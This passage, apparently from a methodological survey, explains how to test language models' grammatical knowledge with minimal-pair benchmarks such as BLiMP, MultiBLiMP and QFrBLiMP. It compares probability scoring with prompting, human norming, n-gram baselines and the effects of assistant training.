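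| Model | Total (%) | Average per token (%) | SLOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoGPT2, pretrained | 93.9 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| RoBERT, pretrained | 92.5 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Small GPT-2, trained on a million words of video captions | 53.0 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

RoGPT2 is slightly ahead of RoBERT by total and behind it by the other two scores. The small model seems to be guessing if one looks at the total, but not if one looks at the average. Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens raised its accuracy only to 55.1%, which suggests that the way the tokenizer splits words matters here. If the grammatical version often has more tokens, averaging favours it for a reason that has nothing to do with grammar. A simple check is to count how often one would be right by always choosing the sentence with more tokens. (Popa and colleagues name the Chinese set ZhoBLiMP as another whose results can depend on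 such corrections.)

A matched design makes these corrections unnecessary. If two sentences have the same number of tokens, dividing by that number cannot change which one scores higher. If they also consist of the same tokens in a different order, *u* is the same for both. When the endings differ, as "fish" and "cabbages" do, the researcher can use each ending in both conditions and compare totals, so each word's frequency cancels.

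This may be why accuracy fell so little when White and Arase filled BLiMP's templates with very rare words. Corrections are still needed to compare unrelated sentences, for example when matching scores with ratings, but they do not remove the influence of a sentence's message on its score. Hu and colleagues give this as their reason for using pairs.

### Counting right answers

A percentage of right answers can hide a fixed preference for one ending. Here are four invented models:

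| Model | Right after "if" (%) | Right after "because" (%) | Right after both (%) | Wrong after both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers "fish" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Prefers "fish", but is sometimes swayed by the grammar | 95 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Always follows the grammar | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The model that always prefers "fish" scores 100% when tested only with "if". Its average over the two conditions is 50%, the same as for the coin toss. Counting an item as correct only when the model is right in both conditions reveals the fixed preference, because the model never changes its answer and so scores 0%.

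This stricter count has a weakness too. The third model gets 20% of items fully right, less than the 25% expected from coin tosses, although the grammar does affect its answers. The researcher should therefore also count the items that are wrong in both conditions. If *a* and *b* are the shares of right answers in the two conditions, then

right in both − wrong in both = a + b − 1

The result is zero for the coin toss and for any fixed preference, and 20 points for the third model. On Li and colleagues' small test set, GPT-3 got only seven of 24 items right in both conditions, about as many as coin tosses would, but it got none wrong in both.

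A count of correct answers doesn't distinguish a narrow preference from an overwhelming one, so researchers should also report the size of the difference in log-probability. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested models before and after they were trained as assistants. The pairs that Gemma 4 got right before this training but wrong afterwards had started with a smaller median difference (5.0) than the pairs it continued to get right (8.0).

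The median is safer than the mean if a few items have enormous gaps. The researcher should again resample by template to calculate margins of error.

### Asking the model

A researcher can ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical instead of reading off probabilities. Dentella, Günther and Leivada did this with ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023). They used 80 sentences that covered eight phenomena. Half of the sentences were grammatical, and they asked about each sentence ten times.

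The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. The GPT-3 version davinci3 was right in 55.6% of cases and said "yes" in 89.1%, which implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. Because it had a nearly fixed preference for "yes", a test with only grammatical sentences would have made it look almost perfect.

The answers were also unstable. When a model was asked the same question ten times, an average of 1.84 answers differed from its more frequent answer. Scoring only the more frequent answer did not help, since the models still accepted too many ungrammatical sentences. Dentella and colleagues argue that anyone who has learned a rule should apply it correctly and consistently. A model does not get tired or distracted, so they expect it to be at least as consistent as a person.

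Part of the instability probably comes from the default settings, which make these models choose their answers partly at random. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% will sometimes answer "no" even though its probabilities have not changed. This randomness does not explain the preference for "yes".

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, object to prompting itself, because to answer a question about a sentence, a model must both have learned the rule and be able to report the result of applying it. Their example is the verb after "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" directly, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that did the second task perfectly would give each verb the same probability as in the first.

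They tested six models, including the two versions of GPT-3 that Dentella and colleagues used. For grammar, they took 735 pairs of sentences from SyntaxGym and BLiMP and compared the probabilities the models gave the sentences with the models' answers to three kinds of question. The probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Models that scored above chance did better when the question showed both sentences than when it asked about one at a time. The more a question differed from plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the probabilities.

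Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer such a question does not prove that it lacks the rule. They suggest that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all, sentence probabilities correspond to competence and answers to performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this distinction for models. He argued that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but a model always computes the same probabilities, so its errors show what it lacks. Hu and Levy reply that a model can correct some errors if the prompt includes examples or if the model writes out its reasoning first.

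In 2024 Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and others again defended the use of probabilities in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. Chen and Jumelet summarise the paper as showing that models agree with people much more closely when researchers compare log-probabilities than when they ask the models questions. Critics reply that people can judge a sentence on its own, so comparing pairs gives models an easier task.

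Answers to yes-or-no questions contain more information than Dentella and colleagues' accuracy figures show. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for the grammatical sentence and 80% for the ungrammatical one, it accepts both and scores 50%. But the odds of "yes" are 19 to 1 for the grammatical sentence and 4 to 1 for the ungrammatical one. Comparing the odds removes the general preference for "yes", just as comparing conditions removes the preference for "fish".

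In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues applied both methods to the same English pairs and concluded that models cannot introspect about their knowledge of grammar. Models with assistant training still had grammatical knowledge that they failed to report when asked.

### What assistant training changes

Chen and Jumelet extended this comparison to 101 languages with MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 pairs that test agreement. They either compared the probabilities of the two sentences or asked the model which one was correct. The table shows accuracy, averaged over all languages, for some of the models they tested:

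| Model | Probability, before assistant training (%) | Probability, after (%) | Question, before (%) | Question, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 80.9 | 79.2 | 54.5 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 84.2 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 85.6 | 76.1 | 84.4 | 82.3 |
| Average of the largest models in six families | 81.9 | 78.3 | 70.1 | 69.6 |

Llama does much worse when asked than when scored by probability, as Hu and Levy would expect. But after assistant training, Gemma 4 does 6.2 points better when asked. So the advantage that probabilities had in 2023 does not hold for all newer models. Tang and Qu got nearly perfect answers on BLiMP by asking commercial models, which also suggests this.

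Chen and Jumelet interpret the drop in the probability scores as a loss of grammatical competence, but a difference in format could also explain it. They scored the original models on plain text, but put the sentences into a chat format for the assistants. In that format, an assistant's probabilities reflect what is likely in a conversation, where an isolated sentence about an unrelated topic is unusual. Scoring the assistants on plain text as well would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

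Putting a short introductory sentence before each pair, such as "This is a sentence in German" written in the language of the pair, raised average accuracy by about two points both before and after assistant training. Researchers who compare models should therefore keep the preceding text the same across models and report it.

### Reasoning before the answer

Chen and Jumelet switched off step-by-step reasoning, so their results do not show how it would affect the answers. Reasoning also makes the probability of an answer hard to calculate. If *r* is a text that the model might write before answering, then

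P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

The sum covers every possible reasoning text, and there are far too many to list. The probability of an answer after one particular text gives only one term's contribution. The researcher has to estimate the sum by running the model many times and counting how often each answer appears.

Reasoning also changes the task, because a model can write down the rule, look for the subject and check the verb. A right answer then shows that the model can work out which sentence is correct, but not that it would use the rule when predicting ordinary text. Reasoning can have a large effect on scores, as Claude's results on the nested sentences of CenterBench showed. Researchers should run the test with and without reasoning where the model allows it, and report the results separately.

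### Models that return no probabilities

Access to probabilities can disappear. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models. With a commercial model that returns only text, the researcher can still do the following:

1. Show both sentences and ask for the better one, then ask again with the order reversed. A model that always chooses the sentence listed first will be right half the time but never in both orders.
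2. Do this in every condition. The item about pets then needs four questions, and coin tosses would get all four right in only 1 of 16 items, or 6.25%.
3. Repeat each question in a new conversation to estimate how often the model gives each answer. This works for clear preferences but not for small probabilities. If an answer never appears in 20 attempts, its probability could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.
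4. Put the same questions to an open model and compare its answers with its sentence probabilities. If they disagree on many items, the wording of the question may be the problem.
5. Record the exact model version, the settings and the date, because the company may change or withdraw the model.

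## Human ratings, and when a small normed set is better

Every score depends on the labels, which record which sentence in each pair the builder considers acceptable. In a generated set, one template determines the labels for hundreds or thousands of pairs, so a mistake in the template can make all of them wrong. Builders therefore ask speakers of the language to judge some of the pairs. In a human-normed set, people have judged every item, which is practical only if the set is fairly small.

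### How people checked BLiMP

Warstadt and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk to recruit self-described native English speakers in the United States, and added questions to catch inattentive raters and bots. Twenty raters chose the better sentence in each of five pairs per paradigm. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual raters agreed in 88.6% of their judgments. A paradigm entered BLiMP only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs. Two other paradigms failed this test.

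The raters saw 335 of the 67,000 pairs, or 0.5%. Their answers suggest that most speakers would reject the labels on about 3.6% of all the pairs, or some 2,400, but nobody knows which ones. The disagreements must be concentrated on particular pairs, so lapses of attention can't be the whole explanation. If every rater had an 88.6% chance of agreeing with the label on every pair, fewer than one pair in 10,000 would lack majority support among 20 raters.

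Five pairs also say little about a paradigm of 1,000. If people would reject the label on a share *q* of its pairs, the chance that the paradigm passes is

P(pass) = (1 − q)⁵ + 5q(1 − q)⁴

A paradigm with 200 bad pairs in its 1,000 (*q* = 0.2) still passes 74% of the time, and one with 300 passes 53% of the time.

A builder can learn more from the same 100 judgments per paradigm by having five people judge each of 20 pairs, rather than 20 people judge each of five. If a fifth of a paradigm's pairs are bad, a sample of five contains no bad pairs 33% of the time, compared with 1% for a sample of 20. A majority of five people is less reliable than a majority of 20, but if each person is right 88.6% of the time, the majority of five wrongly rejects only about 1% of good pairs.

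Cost is the main reason for sampling. BLiMP's raters earned 25 cents for five judgments, which took an estimated one to two minutes. At that rate, 20 judgments on each of the 67,000 pairs would cost $67,000 and take 4,500 to 9,000 hours of work. Three judgments per pair would cost about $10,000.

### Which human score to compare a model with

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, uses the individual figure of 88.6% as its human score. The majority figure may be more accurate, because a majority cancels out lapses of attention, which don't affect a program comparing two probabilities. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) also suggests that the majority figure may be more accurate, but on the grounds that people judged only 335 pairs while models are tested on all 67,000.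 That reason is weak, since a small sample makes the individual figure less precise but not too low.

Whether a model is compared with the individual or the majority figure can change the conclusion. The best model in the review by Bazin and colleagues scored 86% after training on 100 million words, less than three points below the individual figure but about ten below the majority. The individual figure is suitable for comparing a model with a typical person doing the same task, while the majority figure is better for finding out whether the model has learned the distinctions that speakers share. A score of 100% is not a sensible target in either case, because a model can reach it only by agreeing with labels that most raters reject.

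Human scores also vary by area of grammar. Individual raters agreed with BLiMP's labels in 97.5% of judgments on words like "themselves", but in only 84.9% on islands. A researcher who compares a model with people on one construction should use the human score for that construction.

### Sets in which people judge every pair

For *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) had 12 native speakers judge every pair in the Quebec French set whose duplicates and swapped labels were described earlier. They describe 1,761 pairs covering 20 phenomena, while the later release has 1,711. The sentences come from an online guide by the Office québécois de la langue française, the public body that promotes standard French in Quebec. The guide marks correct examples in green and incorrect ones in red, and the researchers used these colours as the labels.

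Collecting judgments on every pair lets researchers find the doubtful ones. On average, 86% of the judges agreed with the majority on a pair. Agreement was 96% for the choice between the verb endings "-é" and "-er", which sound alike, but only 70% for prepositions left without an object. Some pairs fell well below the average. For "La majorité des amis de Pierre organisent une fête" ("Most of Pierre's friends are throwing a party"), half the judges preferred this plural verb and half preferred the singular "organise", so a model should not lose marks for either.

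The number of doubtful labels is uncertain. Beauchemin and colleagues' published percentages imply that the majority chose the other sentence in 196 pairs (11%). Tang and Qu used the released judgments and counted only 112 pairs (6.6%) in which at most half the judges supported the label. Tang and Qu had removed 18 duplicates, which is too few to explain the difference.

Some labels also reflect style advice. One pair contrasts "copinages" with the English loanword "plugs", and 11 of the 12 judges chose the French word. The researchers had asked which sentence was well written, a question that brings school rules to mind. They had also held a practice session and told the judges which phenomena to watch for. The judgments are therefore better evidence of what educated speakers consider correct than of what they would say.

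On subject islands, the majority of the 12 judges agreed with the label in 75% of the pairs, while Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters matched it in 98%. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that models can apply such rules more precisely than people do. But the higher score shows only that the model matched the labels more often, and the judges' disagreement means the labels may be wrong about how people use the language.

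### Language models as validators

Checking every pair would be cheap if language models replaced the human judges. Tang and Qu tested this replacement on the 348 BLiMP pairs with published human judgments. They repeatedly shuffled each pair's judges, used the first one, three or five as a panel, and treated the opinion of the rest as correct. They then compared the panels with three language models, which either chose the better sentence of a pair or rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5. A panel or model flags a pair when it does not prefer the sentence labelled acceptable.

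| Validator | Agreement with the other judges (%) | Share of rejected labels it flags (%) | Share of its flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9 | 47 | 16 |
| Majority of five people | 93.4 | 44 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing | 95.3 | 9 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing | 94.0 | 20 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna, choosing | 93.7 | 17 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating | 90.1 | 39 | 19 |

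When the models chose between sentences, they agreed with the other judges more often than five people did, but they flagged only 9% to 20% of the labels that people reject, while one person flagged 47%. Because most labels are right, a program that approved every label would agree with the human majority on about 95% of the pairs without finding any errors.

People rejected only 19 of the 348 labels, so the difference between 9% and 47% amounts to roughly seven pairs. Tang and Qu had decided in advance to compare the best model with a panel of three people, using a score that combines the last two columns. The model did worse, but the margin of error for the difference included zero. In the Quebec French set, where people rejected 112 labels, the models flagged 38% to 46% of them by choosing, compared with 50% for one person. Models therefore seem to miss more bad labels than a person does,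 but the gap may differ in size on sets other than BLiMP.

The models' false alarms cause a different problem. Ten open models were 18.9 points less accurate on pairs that Gemini's ratings had flagged although people supported the label. Some of this gap reflects ordinary difficulty, since the models were also 13.7 points less accurate on pairs that one person had flagged and 21.7 points less accurate on pairs that a majority of three had flagged. In the same analysis, the gap for Gemini's ratings was 19.5 points, larger than the gap for one person but similar to the gap for three. When models chose between the sentences instead, the gap was 27.5 to 30.4 points.

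Tang and Qu suggest that the validators and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, though they did not test this directly. The pair with "copinages" and "plugs" fits this explanation. Six of their seven validators (three models with two methods each, plus a majority vote) flagged it, and eight of the ten tested models preferred the English word.

The effect of filtering with a language model instead of people depends on the test set. On the Quebec French set, filtering by Gemini's ratings removed 426 pairs, though people had rejected the labels of only 85 of them, and kept 27 pairs whose labels people had rejected. All ten models scored higher on the remaining pairs than on a version filtered by people, by 3.4 points on average. On BLiMP and a Dutch set, the two kinds of filtering gave almost the same average score. The ranking of the models hardly changed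 in any version. Filtering by a language model is therefore riskier for measuring how much grammar a model has learned than for finding out which of two models is better.

### Uniform templates and n-gram baselines

Correct labels do not guarantee that a pair tests the intended rule. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, argue that generated sets vary too little in structure. In four of BLiMP's six paradigms on subject-verb agreement, the verb comes straight after its subject. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could get all six right by making the verb agree with the first noun, without identifying the subject.

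They measured the problem with n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it and cannot represent sentence structure. They trained two 5-gram models on transcripts of speech to children, one using words and the other using only parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb". They compared these with BabyBERTa, a small neural network trained on the same transcripts. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on about a third of BLiMP's paradigms (23 of 67 in the paper's table, 21 in its text). The same was true for 11 of the 23 paradigms in Zorro, a generated set with simpler vocabulary for models of this kind.

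This is good evidence that BabyBERTa's average score doesn't prove it learned grammar from speech to children. It is weaker evidence that a third of BLiMP can be solved by counting words, because a 5-gram model can beat a network that is close to guessing. The 5-gram model in Warstadt and colleagues' comparison was trained on 3.1 billion words of news and scored only 61.2% on the whole set, so short word sequences are not enough for most of BLiMP.

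Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also counted a pair as correct if either 5-gram model got it right. By this method, the two models together scored 83.4% on Zorro, above BabyBERTa's 78.9%. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and the figure is less impressive than it looks because two coin tosses would score 75%. The models scored 63.4% and 57.6% separately, so if their errors were unrelated, at least one would be right on about 84.5% of pairs (1 − 0.366 × 0.424).

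In another experiment, the researchers wrote a simple rule for each paradigm that uses only the position or presence of certain words. One rule chooses the sentence whose third-last word is "the". These rules averaged 84.4% on BLiMP and 94.0% on Zorro, and solved 14 paradigms of each set perfectly. The researchers could inspect the sentences and labels when they wrote the rules, whereas a language model trained on ordinary text has no such help. The result shows that the items can be solved without knowledge of structure, but not that any model solves them that way.

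An n-gram baseline is most useful when it is trained on the same text as the model under test. On the hand-written items in the Romanian set by Popa and colleagues, a model that looks back two words scored 62% after training on a million words, and a small GPT-2 trained on the same words scored 65%. The GPT-2 score is little evidence that the network has learned sentence structure, because its lead is so small. Researchers should report the baseline for each paradigm separately, because an average can hide that the baseline solves some paradigms and scores far below 50% on others.

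Human-normed sets need such baselines too, since people can agree with a label without noticing a shortcut to it. The Quebec French results contain a likely example. Beauchemin and colleagues scored sentences word by word, which does not suit CamemBERT, a French model trained to fill in blanks. It scored 39% on verb endings and 23% on the negation of infinitives, but 90% to 100% on the four kinds of islands. A model that fails at basic grammar is unlikely to have mastered islands, so the high scores probably reflect some simpler difference between the sentences, such as their length.

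### A set of rated sentences: LI-Adger

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues instead recommend LI-Adger, a collection of sentences that linguists had used as evidence. It has 519 sentence types, 300 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from a syntax textbook by David Adger. Jon Sprouse and colleagues wrote eight plausible sentences of each type, with matched words across the versions being compared, and had many people rate them. In the main task, magnitude estimation, raters give each sentence a number for how acceptable it is relative to a reference sentence.

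The collection covers 255 contrasts, compared with BLiMP's 67 paradigms. Its ratings also show how large each contrast is. The table gives two examples, with ratings on a scale where 0 is a rater's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

| Sentence labelled acceptable | Rating | Sentence labelled unacceptable | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| John tried to win. | 1.45 | John tried himself to win. | −0.87 |
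| Sarah counted the change accurately. | 1.23 | Sarah accurately counted the change. | 1.21 |

People clearly share the first judgment. The second pair comes from a published argument about word order, but people found both sentences fine. If they had only chosen between the two, a slight preference for the first sentence could have produced a majority that agreed with the label. A model that prefers "Sarah accurately counted the change" should not lose marks for it.

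Another advantage of a small normed set is its plausible content. A 2018 study by Sprouse and others found that implausibility may influence people's judgments even when they only choose between two sentences. Human scores on absurd generated sentences may therefore underestimate how well people know the rules.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues sorted the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and tested BabyBERTa and larger models. Every model fell further short of human performance than it did on BLiMP. A trigram model, which looks back only two words, did about as well as the BabyBERTa models when its scores were corrected with SLOR. But it had trained on 100 million words, about 20 times as many as the BabyBERTa version trained on speech to children. The result is a reason to be cautious about the test, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of model learn equally well from the same text.

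They also measured how much scores varied among the eight sentences of each type, which share a structure and so should get similar ratings from a speaker who judges by structure. The average standard deviation within a type was 0.29 for human ratings and from 0.45 to about 0.55 for the neural models' scores. The researchers take this difference as a sign that the models do not judge sentences as people do.

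This conclusion does not follow for grammar. A sentence's probability depends on its words and message, so scores will vary among eight sentences with different words even if the model applies the rule perfectly. The trigram model was the closest to people on this measure, at 0.33, although it cannot represent structure. It would be fairer to measure how much the score gap between the good and bad versions varies across matched pairs.

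The contrasts in LI-Adger are not sorted by grammatical phenomenon, so an average over them is hard to interpret. Many of the examples come from a textbook and a journal, so they may also be in models' training data, along with the linguists' verdicts.

### What generated sets do better

The clearest advantage of a generated set is precision. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* independent items has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of

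SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 24 items and a model that guesses, this is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24) = 0.102, or about 10 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large:

| Independent items | Standard error at 50% (points) | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10.2 | 20 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 |

On a 24-item test, a model has to get at least 18 right before a researcher can rule out guessing at the usual 5% level. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would reach that score in only 39% of such tests, so failing to beat chance on a small set is weak evidence that a model has not learned the rule. The smaller of the two hand-written sets in the counterfactual study had 24 items, so some of its disagreement with the generated set could have been due to chance.

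Generating more sentences narrows the margin of error only if they come from enough different templates. With a small set, researchers can still detect large effects if they compare conditions within each item, as psychologists do in reading experiments, but they cannot measure a difference of two or three points between models.

Another advantage of generating items by program is that they can be new to the model. The guide behind the Quebec French set is public, and Beauchemin and colleagues warn that models may have learned its sentences in training. To reduce this risk, *RuBLiMP* (2024), which has 45,000 Russian pairs made from existing texts, includes only pairs whose grammatical sentence was not flagged by a method for detecting the training data of the models concerned. Such methods can miss sentences, whereas a program can write new ones after a model's training has ended. The researcher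 should keep the new items private until after the test. The templates should also change, because a model trained on BLiMP may know its sentence frames even when the words are new.

Generation also lets the researcher respond to results. If a model seems to favour the nearest noun, she can add a condition that separates this tendency from the rule and run the test again the same day. Changing a normed set takes longer because altered sentences need new ratings.

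### Combining the two

Some recent sets have a small part that many people have judged and a larger part that a few people have checked. BLiMP-NL, the Dutch set that Michelle Suijkerbuijk and colleagues published in 2025, has 84 paradigms of 100 pairs each. According to Popa and colleagues, ten pairs in each paradigm are hand-written. Suijkerbuijk's team generated the other 90 semi-automatically and checked them by hand.

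Native speakers of Dutch rated single sentences from BLiMP-NL on a seven-point scale, and no rater saw both sentences of a pair. This prevents a direct comparison from exaggerating a small difference. To turn the ratings into a measure of support for the label, Tang and Qu first adjusted them for how each person used the scale. They then calculated

support = P(good > bad) + ½ P(good = bad)

where "good" is a random rating of the sentence labelled acceptable and "bad" is one of its partner. A value of 1 means that every rating of the first sentence is higher, and 0.5 means that people do not distinguish the two. Support was at or below 0.5 for 38 of the 756 rated pairs, or 5%, similar to BLiMP's 5.5%.

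The Romanian set follows the same plan with more judges. In all, 260 people took part, and between 50 and 56 of them judged each hand-written pair. The majority supported the label on all but one of the 488 items meant to contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. That figure leaves out 20 of the 528 items participants saw, which the researchers later excluded because they were flawed or had no consistent answer. Careless items still have to be removed, and having many judges helps to find them.

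For the model-written part, two or three people judged whether the intended sentence, both sentences, or neither was correct. This is more informative than a forced choice, which doesn't show when a rater finds both sentences acceptable.

Repeating some items shows how stable the human results are. Ten Romanian pairs appeared in two of the experiments, with different participants. One group chose the intended sentence 97.2% of the time and the other 93.0%, and their results across the ten pairs correlated at only 0.61. Even with 50 judges, a difference of a few points between two items is weak evidence of a real difference.

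Having both parts also lets a builder check one against the other. The hand-written and model-written Romanian pairs ranked 19 models in almost the same order, so the large, model-written part is suitable for comparing models. But the pretrained models scored higher on the model-written pairs, so the hand-written part is the better guide to their level.

A researcher with a modest budget could write ten pairs per paradigm by hand and have at least 20 people judge each pair. She could then generate the rest from several templates and have three people check a random sample from each template. If the model's scores on the handwritten and generated pairs differ by more than the margin of error, she should look for the cause before reporting an average.

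### Choosing a set

| Purpose | Suitable set | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a model uses a rule or a shortcut | Generated, with conditions that separate the two | n-gram baseline for each template |
| Measure a small difference between models | Large generated set with many templates | Margin of error calculated by template |
| Compare a model with people's graded judgments | Normed set of plausible sentences, such as LI-Adger | Whether the model has encountered the examples |
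| Compare a model with people's reading behaviour | Original items from the reading experiment | Whether the effect is large enough for so few items |
| Test a dialect or a disputed construction | Set in which speakers judge every pair | Whether the labels reflect usage or official advice |
| Test a model that may have trained on public sets | Newly generated, unpublished items | New templates as well as new words |
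| Cover the grammar of a language that has no test set | Mixed set | Agreement between the hand-written and generated parts |

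## What a score shows about competence

A well-built test gives a trustworthy score, but getting from the score to a rule takes premises of its own. For subject-verb agreement, the argument starts like this:

1. The two sentences of each pair differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject.
2. The model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability in far more pairs than guessing would.
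3. So the model's probabilities are sensitive to agreement in these sentences.

To conclude that the model has learned the rule, the researcher has to add two more premises:

4. No simpler habit would choose the same sentences.
5. The model would also succeed with other words and structures to which the rule applies.

A claim about competence also assumes that the model uses this knowledge when it predicts ordinary text. This assumption is easier to defend for probability scores, which come from the same kind of prediction, than for prompted judgments.

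### Why more items of the same kind don't help

Matched wording supports premise 1, and a large number of items supports premise 2. Neither does anything for premise 4. The table compares the agreement rule with two simpler habits:

| Beginning of the sentence | Verb by the rule | Verb by first noun | Verb by nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | is | is | are |
| Near the cabinets, the key | is | are | is |
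| The cabinets that the key to the doors | opens | open | open |

Suppose a model with the rule chooses the right verb 90% of the time, and a model with the first-noun habit matches the verb to the first noun equally often. On sentences like "The key to the cabinets", both would score 90%, so adding more such items would not distinguish them. On sentences like the one in the last row, the model with the rule would still score 90%, but the model with the habit would score 10%. Each right answer there multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each wrong one divides them by 9. If the items are independent, eight right answers and two wrong ones multiply the odds by 9⁶, or more than half a million.

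Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that no agreement items in BLiMP distinguish a model that makes the verb agree with its subject from one that makes it agree with the first noun. They also note that a 5-gram model trained on news scores only slightly worse than the neural models when the verb directly follows its subject, but far below chance when another noun intervenes. The items with an intervening noun therefore show that the neural models have learned some long-distance pattern, but not which one.

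Testing a model on more than one construction can reveal that it relies on a shortcut. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment by Soo-Hwan Lee and Sebastian Schuster on pronouns such as "herself". In "Anna persuaded the boys to defend themselves", "themselves" refers to the nearest noun, "boys". In "Anna promised the boys to defend herself", "herself" refers to the subject, "Anna". GPT-2 was almost perfect on sentences with "persuaded" but at chance on sentences with "promised", where it tended to match the pronoun to the nearest noun. If the test had left out verbs like "promise", GPT-2 would have seemed to have mastered the rule.

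A model can also score well by learning associations between function words, which remain when the content words are replaced. It can learn that "anymore" tends to follow "not" without learning which negations permit it. The 5-gram models that Güven and colleagues trained for their multilingual set of polarity items averaged 63.2%. Short word sequences therefore explain part of a score on such items, though neural models scored far higher in English.

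A common argument about language acquisition, made by Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman in 2022, is that a model's success is more informative than its failure. If a model with no advantage over a child passes a test that requires grammar, then at least one learner can acquire that grammar from text alone. A failure, however, may have a cause specific to that model. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that the argument holds only if the test requires grammar. If the model can pass in some other way, its success is inconclusive too.

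### What a low score can mean

A low score has at least five possible causes, and the researcher can check each one differently:

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| The model has not learned the rule | Whether it is also near 50% with ordinary sentences, common words and a simple task |
| The sentences are unusual | Whether it does better on plausible sentences with the same structure, and whether people also struggle |
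| The task makes other demands | Whether probabilities give a better result than questions do |
| The construction was rare in training | Whether it learns the rule from additional examples |
| Another preference outweighs the rule | Whether it scores far below 50%, or does well in one condition and badly in its counterpart |

A model that has learned nothing relevant should be right about half the time. If a model is right in only 20% of pairs, something other than the rule, such as a common phrase, consistently favours the ungrammatical sentence. A score this low does not show whether the model has also learned the rule.

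Task demands are the challenges of a test that are unrelated to the ability under study. The term comes from research on children, who may fail a task because they misunderstand the question or forget part of it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes these demands from difficulty. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a demand for reading comprehension.

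One study compared easier and harder ways of testing the same ability in open models of different sizes. For grammar, the easier method compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences, and the harder one asked the model which sentence was more correct. Across four kinds of task, models scored lower with the harder method, and the gap was largest for small models and for models early in training.

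A demanding test can therefore make a grammatical ability seem to emerge only in large models, when small ones have it but cannot show it in that format. The shrinking gap also fits the later finding that Gemma 4 did better when asked than when scored by probability, at least after assistant training.

### Adding the missing sentences

It is hard to study rare grammatical constructions by counting them in billions of words of training text. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) instead changed the training text in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text and chose the nine BLiMP paradigms on which it scored lowest, all below 50%.

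For each paradigm, they had a language model write documents in many genres, with the target construction embedded in them. They then trained a new GPT-2 with these documents in place of 1% of the web text, which gave it about 3,000 examples of the construction. A control model received the same amount of synthetic text without a target. The table gives accuracy, where guessing would score 50%:

| Paradigm | Web text only (%) | With unrelated synthetic text (%) | With target construction (%) |
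|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of "only" over "ever" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| "There" with quantifiers | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |
| Question word or "that", long distance | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| "Himself" at the front of the sentence | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| Gap inside a subject clause | 40.4 | 31.3 | 52.2 |
| Question word split from its noun, echo question | 45.3 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
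| Question word split from its noun, joined clauses | 46.5 | 40.7 | 62.4 |
| "Himself" near a distracting noun | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

With the additional text, accuracy rose in eight of the nine paradigms, but the model ended clearly above chance in only four of those eight. Two stayed below 50%. The other two reached 51.8% and 52.2%, which are compatible with guessing because the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 pairs per paradigm.

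The control supports the claim that the construction itself raised scores. But some scores changed by 8 to 11 points in the control without any relevant examples, which suggests that part of the smaller gains could come from chance differences between training runs.

About 30 examples were enough to raise accuracy on pairs such as "It's himself that Mark praised" and "*It's himself that praised Mark" from 37.2% to 72.3%. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6% on the same paradigm. So a low score, even from a very large model, is not evidence that this kind of network cannot learn the construction.

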